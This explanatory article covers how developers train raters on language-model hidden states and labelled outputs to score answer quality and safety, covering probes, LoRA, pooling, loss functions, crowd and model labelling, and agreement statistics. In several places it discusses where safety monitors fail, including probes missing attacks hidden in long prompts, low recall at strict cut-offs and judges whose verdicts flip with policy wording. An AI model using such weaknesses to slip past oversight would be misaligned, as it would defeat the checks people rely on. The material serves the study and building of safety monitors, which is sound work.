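# Fine-tuning language models on labelled outputs so that their hidden states predict quality or safety

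## What does it mean for hidden states to predict quality or safety?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To do this, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Suppose people mark several thousand chatbot answers as "safe" or "unsafe", or grade them out of 5 for helpfulness. Developers can then train a small add-on to predict these marks from the hidden states. They can also train the network itself on the marked answers, which makes the hidden states better predictors of the marks. Either way, the result is a program that takes an answer and returns a score.

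Raters of the simpler kind already run in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that Google DeepMind has used to catch people who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Those raters, like the ones in several of the best-documented experiments, score the user's request rather than the model's answer, but they work the same way.

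In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model on a large and varied body of unlabelled text, then on labelled examples for particular tasks, because unlabelled text was plentiful and labelled examples were scarce. The first stage is now called pre-training. The second is called fine-tuning, which means further training some or all of the model's weights on a narrower dataset.

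### A fluent answer and a clumsy one

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. One answer might be, "Yes, that's fine. Ibuprofen is one of the most effective options for back pain, and you can take it alongside your warfarin. Just have it with food." Another might be, "no dont take together, is more bleeding, stomach specially. paracetamol mostly ok but pharmacist must ask first."

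The clumsy answer is correct. Britain's NHS, in *Cautions with other medicines*, advises people on warfarin to tell their doctor before they start ibuprofen. Patient.info explains in *Can I take 200 and Warfarin together?* that both drugs thin the blood, in different ways, and that ibuprofen can also irritate the stomach lining, which may then bleed. Schmidt (2025), in *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation*, followed 114,119 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Among those on warfarin, the rate of hospital-diagnosed bleeding was 46% higher with painkillers of ibuprofen's class than without them (95% confidence interval 7% to 98%).

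Whether a hidden state predicts quality depends on which quality is meant, and each criterion needs its own labels. Of two answers to a medical question, the first might rank higher on "is well written" and the second on "gives no dangerous advice". If the well-written answers in a training set also happen to be the medically sound ones, a rater can score well on safety by measuring fluency. It will then wrongly rate the first answer as safer than the second.

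### From text to vectors

The standard design for a large language model is the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector for each. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, with 512 in the original transformer and thousands in large models today. Each token's vector passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The vector for a given token after a given block is called a hidden state, or activation. A model with 80 blocks computes 4,800 hidden states when it processes a question and answer totalling 60 tokens.

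Inside a block, one step works on each token separately. The other step, attention, moves information between tokens. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin give first, the output of attention at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and before it:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose vectors resemble the vector at $i$. Real models use learned matrices to compare and sum the vectors, but the sum still includes only positions $j \le i$, so no information passes from later tokens to earlier ones.

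That limit is why raters so often use the last token. When the question and answer are in one sequence, the hidden state at the first word of the fluent answer, "Yes", can depend only on the question and that word. At the final full stop, it can depend on every word, including the question's mention of warfarin and the answer's reassurance, which contradicts medical advice.

The hidden state at the last token can summarise the whole text, but it need not. Pre-training shapes it to help predict what comes next, and a verdict on the whole text may or may not help with that. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built raters to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Raters that used only the last token did consistently badly, while those that averaged over all the tokens were among the best. In *Cost-Effective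 Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite when they added a question at the end of the text about whether it contained harmful biological information. Using the hidden state at the end of that question worked better than a plain average over the text. The two teams worked on different tasks and models, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results fit the idea that the last token makes a good summary when the text ends with a question about the whole.

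### Three ways to get a rating

A head is a small layer, usually a linear one, that turns a hidden state into an output. Every language model comes with one already, which converts the last block's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. For a rater, developers attach a different head:

$$s = \sigma(v \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $v$ define a direction, and the score depends on how far $h$ lies along it. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, with the fluent answer at (2, −1) and the clumsy one at (−1, 2). A style head with weights (1, 0) scores the fluent answer higher, while a safety head with weights (0, 1) scores the clumsy one higher. The same model's hidden states can therefore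 support opposite rankings.

The way to get a rating with the least compute is to leave the model unchanged and train only $v$ and $b$. This gives a frozen probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used such probes on networks that classify images. They compared the probes to thermometers because they can be inserted at many places and take measurements without influencing the model. If the model is running anyway, because it is the chatbot itself, its hidden states are already computed and the probe adds almost no computation.

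One can also train the model itself. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write both kinds of rater as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B$ is the network, with weights $B$, that turns an input $x$ into a vector. A probe holds $B$ at its pre-trained value $B_0$ and adjusts only $v$. Fine-tuning starts from the same $B_0$ but adjusts both $v$ and $B$, so the vectors themselves change. If the pre-trained vectors for dangerous and harmless answers are mixed together, no choice of $v$ will separate them, but fine-tuning can move them apart.

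Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many developers use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix $\theta_0$ as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer with input $x$ then produces

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 8 trains two matrices with 65,536 entries in total. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports a 10,000-fold cut in the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Developers usually start $\theta_B$ at zero, so on the first step of training the model computes exactly what it did before. After training, they can add the product $\theta_B \theta_A$ to $\theta_0$, and the model runs at its original speed. LoRA freezes the original weights but still changes the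 hidden states, so a rater made with LoRA is a fine-tuned rater rather than a probe.

Cunningham and colleagues took an intermediate approach, retraining only the last layers of a model and leaving every hidden state below them unchanged. Retraining a single layer performed nearly as well as retraining all of them, and retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers showed no clear further gain.

The remaining option is to ask. A developer puts the answer into a prompt, asks a language model whether the advice is dangerous, and takes the verdict from the reply. This is a generative judge, and it needs no labels and no training, though it does need a run of a full language model for every answer. (Reward models, which usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, are close relatives of the fine-tuned rater.)

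McKenzie and colleagues tried versions of all three methods on their high-stakes task. Their probe used the hidden states at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Their fine-tuned raters were smaller models, of about 1 to 12 billion weights, in which they replaced the usual head with a linear one and trained the whole network. Because prompted models often refused to give a written verdict, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two ready-made continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. The largest prompted models did best overall. The probe performed about as well as the medium-sized models, using roughly a millionth of the compute.

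This is good evidence that probes are worth having. It is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning adds, because the probe used a 70-billion-parameter model and the fine-tuned raters were much smaller. To isolate the effect of changing the hidden states, one would have to probe and fine-tune the same model on the same labels.

### Measuring a rater

Accuracy is the share of cases that a rater puts on the correct side of a cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

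For example, a rater that scores danger might give three unsafe answers (the positive cases) 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two safe answers 0.45 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies four of the five correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. AUROC is the share of unsafe-safe pairs in which the unsafe answer scores higher. This holds for five of the six pairs here (the exception is 0.4 against 0.45), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

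Accuracy and AUROC can give very different pictures of the same rater. If one answer in a hundred is unsafe, a rater that gives every answer the same low score is 99% accurate but catches no unsafe answers, and its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC can also make a rater look better than it is. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a cut-off strict enough to flag only 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Performance at strict cut-offs matters most when a rater runs on millions of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at such cut-offs, and use a version that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

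All of these figures depend on where the test cases come from. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A change of source is called a distribution shift. For example, if the labelled training answers are short, in English and about common painkillers, a new answer from the same set is an in-distribution test, while a rambling conversation in Portuguese about herbal remedies is out-of-distribution. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately made the shift large. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write their training examples and took most of their test sets from elsewhere, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

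### Created or exposed?

A fine-tuned rater may rank a clumsy warning above a fluent but dangerous reassurance. The pre-trained model's hidden states may already have separated dangerous advice from sound advice, so that fine-tuning only made the distinction easy to use. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have created the distinction.

In one strict sense, training never adds information about an answer. A hidden state is a function of the text, and by the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio cite, a function of the text cannot carry more information about a label than the text does. But information can be present and still be hard to use. In their example, a printout of the raw bytes of a lion photograph contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the picture. Later layers of a network similarly make information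 easier to use. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input got 99% of cases wrong and a probe on the last block got 31% wrong, although the layers in between had added no information about what the photograph showed.

It is useful to check whether a simple head can detect the distinction in the hidden states before fine-tuning. In the drug example, if pre-training on medical text has already separated advice to mix interacting drugs from safe advice in the hidden states, a few hundred labels might be enough to find the region where the unsafe advice lies. The resulting rater should probably then work for pairs of drugs that no label mentioned. But if the model never learned that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, it has to learn this from the labels, pair by pair. A high score on more answers about the same drugs would then give a hospital very little evidence about how the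 rater would perform on the next drug.

Whether ratings remain accurate on new data therefore needs a separate test, and even raters that draw on a capable model can fail it. The probes that Kramár and colleagues took from earlier work did well on short prompts but became unreliable when the same kind of attack appeared in a long one.

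## How are outputs labelled against a criterion?

A rater learns to tell good answers from bad ones by training on labelled examples of each, so the labelling rules determine what it learns. LaMDA, a family of Google chatbot models with up to 137 billion weights, is an early and unusually well-documented case. The paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the questions crowdworkers answered, the voting rules, and the format in which the model received the results.

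### The questions behind LaMDA's labels

One group of people chatted with the model, and crowdworkers then judged its responses. To rate quality, the crowdworkers answered up to three questions about each response: whether it was sensible (it made sense in context and contradicted nothing said earlier), whether it was specific to the conversation, and whether it was interesting (it would catch someone's attention or was witty, unexpected or insightful).

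The first two questions come from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced an earlier chatbot called Meena. Sensibleness alone rewards dull replies, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it. Specificity penalizes replies that would fit many other conversations, such as "Me too" when someone says they love Eurovision. Interestingness penalizes replies that are sensible and specific but still useless, such as telling someone to throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it.

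The name of a criterion can be a poor guide to what its labels record. For safety, the crowdworkers checked each response against a list of rules about harm, unfair bias and misinformation. One rule covers advice about medical issues and drugs. Under a literal reading, both answers to the warfarin question break it, the correct warning as well as the dangerous reassurance, and a rater trained on such labels would not learn to tell the two apart. For sensibleness, crowdworkers were told to mark down anything factually wrong, so they might mark down the false reassurance if they knew that the drugs interact.

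The quality data came from 6,400 dialogues with 121,000 turns. A summary table in the same paper gives 61,000 turns, perhaps because it counts only the model's turns. The safety data came from 8,000 dialogues with 48,000 turns, in which some people chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules. Even so, 41,810 of the 48,348 labelled responses (86%) were labelled safe.

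Five crowdworkers judged each response for quality, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a response counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three said "yes". Three crowdworkers judged each response for safety, and a response counted as safe if, on every safety objective, at least two marked "no violation".

The safety rule can pass a response that all three crowdworkers think breaks a rule. Suppose one sees a bias problem, another sees a risk of harm and the third sees misinformation. Each objective still gets two votes of "no violation", so the response passes. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a much larger crowd re-rate conversations from the same safety data, and combined each person's answers first. One "yes" to any question about a violation made that person's overall label "unsafe". Under this rule, all three people in the example would label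 the response unsafe.

### From labels to a filter

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each label as text. A training example contains the conversation, a marker, the response, the name of an attribute and the rating, in that order, so it might end in "SENSIBLE 1" or "UNSAFE 0" (for UNSAFE, 0 is the good rating). The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, is computed only on the rating token, so these examples teach the model to predict the rating without teaching it to write the response, which may be bad. The model's existing token-prediction head predicts the rating from the hidden state just before it.

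The same model also wrote the responses. Once it had produced a candidate, it had already processed the conversation and the response, so each rating cost only a few more tokens. The system dropped any candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose a bland reply gets probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, in that order, and a funny non sequitur gets 0.50, 0.45 and 0.45. With equal weights, the non sequitur scores higher, at 1.40 to 1.02. With the triple weight on the first probability, the bland reply scores higher, at 2.92 to 2.40. A reply that is fairly good on all three, at 0.85, 0.70 and 0.30, beats both with 3.55. Safety is not part of the sum, so a high score cannot make up for failing the safety threshold.

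Thoppilan and colleagues also used the ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of pre-training dialogue, and fine-tuned the model to write similar responses. Fine-tuning improved safety significantly, while making the model larger without fine-tuning did little. After fine-tuning, the largest model's responses were sensible 92.3% of the time. These results describe the finished system, after filtering, ranking and further training, so they are only indirect evidence that the ratings were accurate.

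### Labels that depend on each other

If a crowdworker did not mark a response as sensible, the form skipped the question about specificity and recorded "no". It did the same for interestingness if the response was not marked as specific. This kept nonsense from being labelled specific just for being on topic, but it also means that a "no" for specificity may only show that the response was not sensible. For example, suppose the Eurovision fan gets the reply "Me too, I've always hated Eurovision songs." The reply is about Eurovision, but it contradicts itself, so the form records it as not specific.

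In LaMDA's data, then, "specific" means "sensible and specific", and "interesting" means all three. A response cannot get three votes for specific without at least three for sensible. Let $p$ be the probability that a response is sensible, $q$ the probability that a sensible response is also specific, and $r$ the probability that a specific one is also interesting. If the model's predictions respect the labelling rule, the ranking score becomes

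$$3p + pq + pqr = p\,(3 + q + qr)$$

Sensibleness multiplies the whole score, so it counts for more than its weight of three suggests. If the directions for "sensible" and "specific" overlapped in the hidden states of a model trained this way, the labelling form alone could explain the overlap.

### Binary, graded and pairwise labels

LaMDA's labels are binary, recording whether or not a response meets the criterion. A graded label places a response on a scale, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. A pairwise label records which of two responses is better. Each kind needs its own loss, since the model must predict a yes or no, a position on a scale, or the winner of a comparison.

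Binary labels don't record severity. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their scale was coarse and could not express how much worse one unsafe response was than another. Graded labels keep that information if people can apply the scale consistently. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared human labels with those of model judges on long research reports. On a met/not-met scale, they matched with a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 (a score that gives each class equal weight, with 1 as perfect). Adding a third option for partial credit lowered this by about 20 points. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the labels more discriminating. Some of that drop is expected, though, because two people choosing at random between equally likely options agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

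Pairwise labels need no cut-off, but they don't show whether either output meets the criterion. If two answers both wrongly say it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, the labeller still marks one as better.

Developers also have to choose between one overall label and several separate ones. LaMDA's developers labelled each quality criterion separately, which helped them find and fix particular faults, but they merged all the safety rules into a single score. Thoppilan and colleagues called this a key limitation because it prevented anyone from weighting the rules differently. Separate labels can also expose errors that a total score hides. In *iRULER* (2026), agreement between a model's essay scores and those of expert tutors was 0.88 for total scores but only 0.53 to 0.73 for individual criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement.

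### Votes and noise

Suppose 60% of the people who might judge a response would call it sensible. Five of them vote independently. The majority says yes if three, four or five of them do, which has probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

If 60% of people would say that a response meets the criterion, a majority vote of five randomly chosen people will still label it "no" about a third of the time. Two separate panels of five would agree on the label only 57% of the time. The noise is mostly in borderline cases. If 90% of people would say yes, the majority of a panel of five does so 99% of the time. Adding people reduces the noise slowly. With 25 voters, a response that 60% of people would approve still gets a "no" about 15% of the time.

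This noise affects testing as well as training. A rater that always predicted the majority opinion would score only 68% on such responses, so it would look worse than it is.

One remedy is to keep the share of yes votes, 0.6, as a soft label instead of rounding it to yes. Soft labels can also come from a model, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where probes trained on soft labels did about as well as probes trained on hard ones. Another remedy is to trust some voters more than others. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) works out when a simple majority does as well as the best possible rule, which weights each vote by the voter's reliability.

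Voting can't remove an error that everyone shares. If none of the five knows that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, they will all give the dangerous reassurance the same wrong label. Aroyo and colleagues compared a crowd's majority label with labels from trust and safety experts on 350 conversations. After they removed careless raters, each conversation had ratings from 104 people. The crowd and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. With that many raters, chance can explain little of the gap. Most of the conversations were attempts to provoke the chatbot, so ordinary chat would probably produce less disagreement.

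Experts also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether chatbot answers met written medical criteria. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases. The doctor's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, the choice of criterion 15.8%, and the particular case the remaining 81.8%, so differences in strictness between doctors were not the main cause. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This suggests developers would gain more by giving labellers the missing facts, such as the patient's other drugs, than by replacing the strictest doctors, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

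Evaluations may need far more annotators than most projects use. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated the best number of annotators per conversation for comparing systems on the DICES data. On one measure, the estimate rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for how each annotator behaves across conversations.

### Labels written by models

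Generative judges increasingly label the outputs, using a written policy or a rubric (a list of criteria). Most evidence on how well this works comes from benchmarks, which use the judges' verdicts as grades, but a developer can use the same verdicts to train a rater.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two labellers who each call 90% of answers safe would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

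Three studies measured both how well people agreed with each other and how well models agreed with people. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three experts with three models on 4,052 rubric judgements about financial reports. *BLUEX v2* (2026) compared two people with a model on 200 rubric judgements about answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used graded scores for emotional support on three criteria, and compared the models' scores with the average of two experts' scores.

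| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| *FinResearchBench II* | 0.62 on average | 0.69 on average |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | 0.40 to 0.80, by criterion | 0.63 to 0.72, by criterion |

The figures vary a lot for people but little for models, so whether a model seems as good as a person depends heavily on how consistent the people are. Averaging two experts also reduces the effect of their individual quirks, which makes the models in the last row look better.

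Some models grade more leniently than people and others more strictly, so a developer cannot apply the same correction to every model's labels. The judge in *BLUEX v2* most often erred by passing answers that human graders failed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges were stricter than experts about whether rubric items were satisfied.

It is easier to get consistent labels from a model judge than correct ones. *Rubricon* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same rubric judgements, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria, but this figure doesn't measure whether a doctor or lawyer would accept them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method for clarifying rubrics without human labels. The method made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM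 Safety* (2026), one judge gave the same label under all three versions of its prompt in 75.1% of cases. A human labeller matched the final label on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%). With only one human labeller, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to model error.

Some projects keep only the examples on which several models agree. *BabelSafe* (2026) had five models judge whether texts broke written safety rules and discarded any text on which fewer than four agreed. Human annotators agreed with the remaining labels 81.6% of the time on average. They would presumably have agreed less often on the discarded texts, and a rater trained without those texts sees few borderline cases. Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that experts may disagree too. In *FinResearchBench II*, experts split on 60% of the items on which the models disagreed.

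The written policy matters as much as the model that applies it. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two popular safety datasets, give safe/unsafe labels without detailed guidelines, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that models labelling them often disagreed. Even with a full policy, labels can depend on how it is worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small commercial models a safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, then reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent. The rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

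Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges cannot distinguish a real change of policy from a cosmetic one. That seems too strong, because the real changes had a much larger effect. A more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. Half of the cases in their main dataset were deliberately ambiguous, so flips would probably be rarer in ordinary data. But the strict and lenient policies covered the same risks and differed only in phrases such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations". A developer's choice between such phrases, even if made without much thought, may therefore determine a large share of the labels.

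Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong training labels affect a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned a model of about 395 million weights to answer questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a complaint. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training examples. The researchers replaced some of these labels with wrong ones and tested on 1,065 new examples whose labels they left alone. Random errors in 10% of the training labels had no detectable effect on accuracy, but errors in 20% lowered it by 3.4 percentage points and errors in 40% by 8.7.

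Systematic errors did more damage. When the wrong label was always the option the model already tended to confuse with the right one, errors in 20% of the labels lowered performance by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate. These results come mostly from single training runs on synthetic data, and Khan and Misri used the test examples to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. It is still plausible that systematic errors do more harm, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a rater can learn a consistent error as if it were the rule. A model that misapplies a policy tends to do so the same way each time, so its labels could contain few errors and still train the rater to approve one particular kind of bad advice.

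## How does a hidden state become a score, and what does the loss change?

A head takes in one vector, but a model computes a vector for every token after every block, so anyone building a rater has to pick one of these hidden states or combine several. They also have to choose a loss, a formula that turns the gap between scores and labels into a number for training to reduce. Fine-tuning changes the hidden state as well as the head.

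### Which layer, and which tokens?

Kramár and colleagues, like McKenzie and colleagues, attached their probes to a middle layer of the model. Fine-tuned raters more often use the last layer. The standard design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts a small linear head on the final hidden state, often at a token that marks the end of the text. The choice of layer also limits what fine-tuning can change. If the head takes its input after block 31 of 80, blocks 32 to 80 have no effect on the score, so training on the score doesn't change them.

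Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the hidden states of a text's $n$ tokens at the chosen layer. A developer can use the last one, take their mean, or take a weighted average (attention pooling):

$$h = h_n \qquad\quad h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \qquad\quad h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i, \quad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

In the weighted average, $q$ is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the head. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and tokens whose hidden states match $q$ more closely get larger weights. Some developers instead use max pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal from any token.

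Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which ten give dangerous advice. A head that detects danger scores those ten at 4 and the other 190 at −1. The mean is −0.75, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.32, so the answer passes. If attention pooling puts half of the total weight on the ten tokens, the score is 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Max pooling gives 4 and 0.98, but it would give the same result if a single harmless token scored 4 by accident. (For a linear head, averaging the tokens' scores is the same as scoring their average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to draw heatmaps of which words raised a score.)

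Taking the mean over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage more as the prompt gets longer. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues replaced the weighted average with the highest token score along each of several learned directions.

No pooling method works best in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested sentences for environmental, social and governance content. Using the last token worked best for environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

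The choice between the last token and the mean seems to matter less when the model itself is trained. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, used LoRA to train a 3-billion-weight Llama model to sort patents into categories. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. It was 0.853 with the last token and 0.864 with the mean on one dataset, and 0.866 and 0.851 on the other. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, fine-tuned a model to score answers about images and videos. Its average accuracy was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with the mean.

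*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) reports much larger differences with frozen models. Probes trained to detect toxic prompts to a chatbot reached an F1 of 73.5 out of 100 with plain pooling, 80.5 with a learned weighting, and 84.5 with a small attention network. The learned methods were also trained to combine layers, and the largest had 35 million trainable weights against about 3,000 for plain pooling, so the treatment of tokens may explain only part of the gain. Still, a plausible reason for the contrast with fine-tuned models is that fine-tuning can change the blocks so that they move the information the head needs to the last token, whereas in a frozen model the last token holds only what pre-training put there.

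Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tried putting an extra trainable token before the text and feeding that token's hidden state to the head. F1 fell to 0.30 on one dataset and 0 on the other. They attributed this to too little training for the new token. A simpler explanation is that a token at the front receives no information from the text after it, so its hidden state, and therefore the head's output, is the same for every patent.

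### From the vector to the score

The head turns this vector into a raw score, $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights called $v$ earlier. For a yes/no criterion, the probability of a "yes" is $p = \sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. For a grade or a reward, developers usually use $s$ itself, which can be any number.

*CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, is a typical recent case. It adds a linear head with random starting weights to models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, applies the head to the last real token (ignoring the padding that makes texts in a batch equally long), and trains all the weights together.

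A head can have more than one layer, but extra layers add little when the model is trained along with the head. Yang, Ma and colleagues got 64.8% with a two-layer head and 64.0% with a linear one. A small gap would be expected if the fine-tuned blocks can learn most of what a more complex head would learn.

### A written label is also a linear score

LaMDA's method of predicting a rating token, such as "1" or "0", uses nearly the same arithmetic as a separate head.

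A model's output layer has a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. Most current models first normalise the final hidden state, which rescales it to a standard size. If $\bar{h}$ is the result, the probability of token $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot \bar{h} + c_t}}{Z}$$

where $c_t$ is a constant (zero in many models) and $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "1" by that of "0" cancels $Z$, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

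$$\log \frac{P(1)}{P(0)} = (u_1 - u_0) \cdot \bar{h} + (c_1 - c_0)$$

The log-odds of "1" against "0" are therefore a linear score, with $w = u_1 - u_0$ and $b = c_1 - c_0$. The score is linear in the normalised hidden state but not quite in the original one, because normalising divides the vector by its own size.

Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.2, and all other tokens the remaining 0.2. The log-odds of "1" against "0" are $\log(0.6/0.2) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, and $\sigma(1.10) \approx 0.75$ is the probability of "1" given that the output is one of the two labels.

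A new head usually starts with random weights, so its direction means nothing at first. But the vectors for "1" and "0", or for "yes" and "no", come from pre-training, so their difference may already be useful.

The equivalence also holds only when each label is a single token. The probability of a longer label is the product of several token probabilities, each computed from a different hidden state. If developers read the label from generated text instead of comparing probabilities, the output format can greatly affect the results. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained a 7-billion-weight model to write patent categories. On the dataset where a patent could have several categories, F1 was 0.26 when the model wrote letters and 0.84 when it wrote a structured list, largely because their software often could not parse the letters.

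With a good format, the best label-writing models and the best models with a new head showed no statistically detectable difference (p = 0.24 on one dataset and 0.51 on the other). The models with a new head trained less reliably, though. Four of eight runs with the best such model failed in the main experiments, although all eight comparable runs in the test of pooling methods succeeded.

### Three losses for three kinds of label

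For a yes/no label, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -y \log p - (1 - y)\log(1 - p)$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is not. If a safe answer gets a probability $p$ of 0.9 of being safe from the rater, the loss is 0.11. If $p$ is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The formula also works with soft labels, which lie between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 0.6, the loss is lowest when $p$ is 0.6.

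When the label is a grade, a simple loss is squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - y)^2$. A score of 3.2 for an answer graded 4 gives a loss of 0.32. Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, even if labellers do not use the scale that way.

For pairs, most developers use a loss that comes from a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $i$'s strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strengths are $e^{r_i}$ and $e^{r_j}$, where $r$ is the score from the head, this becomes

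$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Adding a constant $k$ to both scores does not change the loss, because $(r_{\text{chosen}} + k) - (r_{\text{rejected}} + k) = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$. Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The head's constant $b$ cancels too, so the data cannot determine it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

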